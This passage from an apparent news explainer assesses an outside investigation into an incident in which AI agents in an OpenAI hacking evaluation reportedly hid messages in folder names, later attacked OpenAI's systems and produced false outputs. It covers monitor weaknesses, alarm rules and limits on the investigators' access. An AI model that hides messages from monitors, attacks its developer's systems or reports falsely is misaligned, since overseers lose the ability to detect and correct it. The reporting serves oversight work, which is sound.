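But this test used a past incident, and OpenAI had already used the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor improved to recognise messages in folder names may do well on this case and still miss the next improvised channel. A stronger test would finalise the monitor's instructions and alarm threshold before trying it on incidents its developers had not seen.

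OpenAI also did not publish a false alarm rate for the retrospective test. Agents in a hacking evaluation routinely write about break-ins, so staff could have missed real alarms among many false ones. Staff had already dismissed one real warning in June.

Monitoring actions might also have worked. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the incident. So the incident supports monitoring these evaluations, but it doesn't establish how much reading the agents' reasoning would have added to a good action monitor.

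OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

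The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than a better monitor would, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. The rule still depends on the monitor classifying the alert as serious. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities in a later three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

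### Criticism of the investigators' access

Before the investigation, METR had listed the access that outside researchers would need after a serious incident, as The Decoder reported. The investigators got only part of it:

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
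| Complete transcripts | A nearly complete set for 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope |

Critics questioned whether the report was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others and marked the parts whose meaning was unclear. The seven questions excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's handling of the incident.

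Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings. OpenAI invited them back twice when they reported that their data was incomplete.

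The criticism is strongest on what the report leaves out. The report could not establish how the models learned this behaviour or how often they had done similar things. But its account of the week it covers includes findings that were awkward for OpenAI, such as the false outputs in the company's own transcripts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes the access as voluntary on OpenAI's part, so outsiders may again need the company's permission to read the traces from the next incident.
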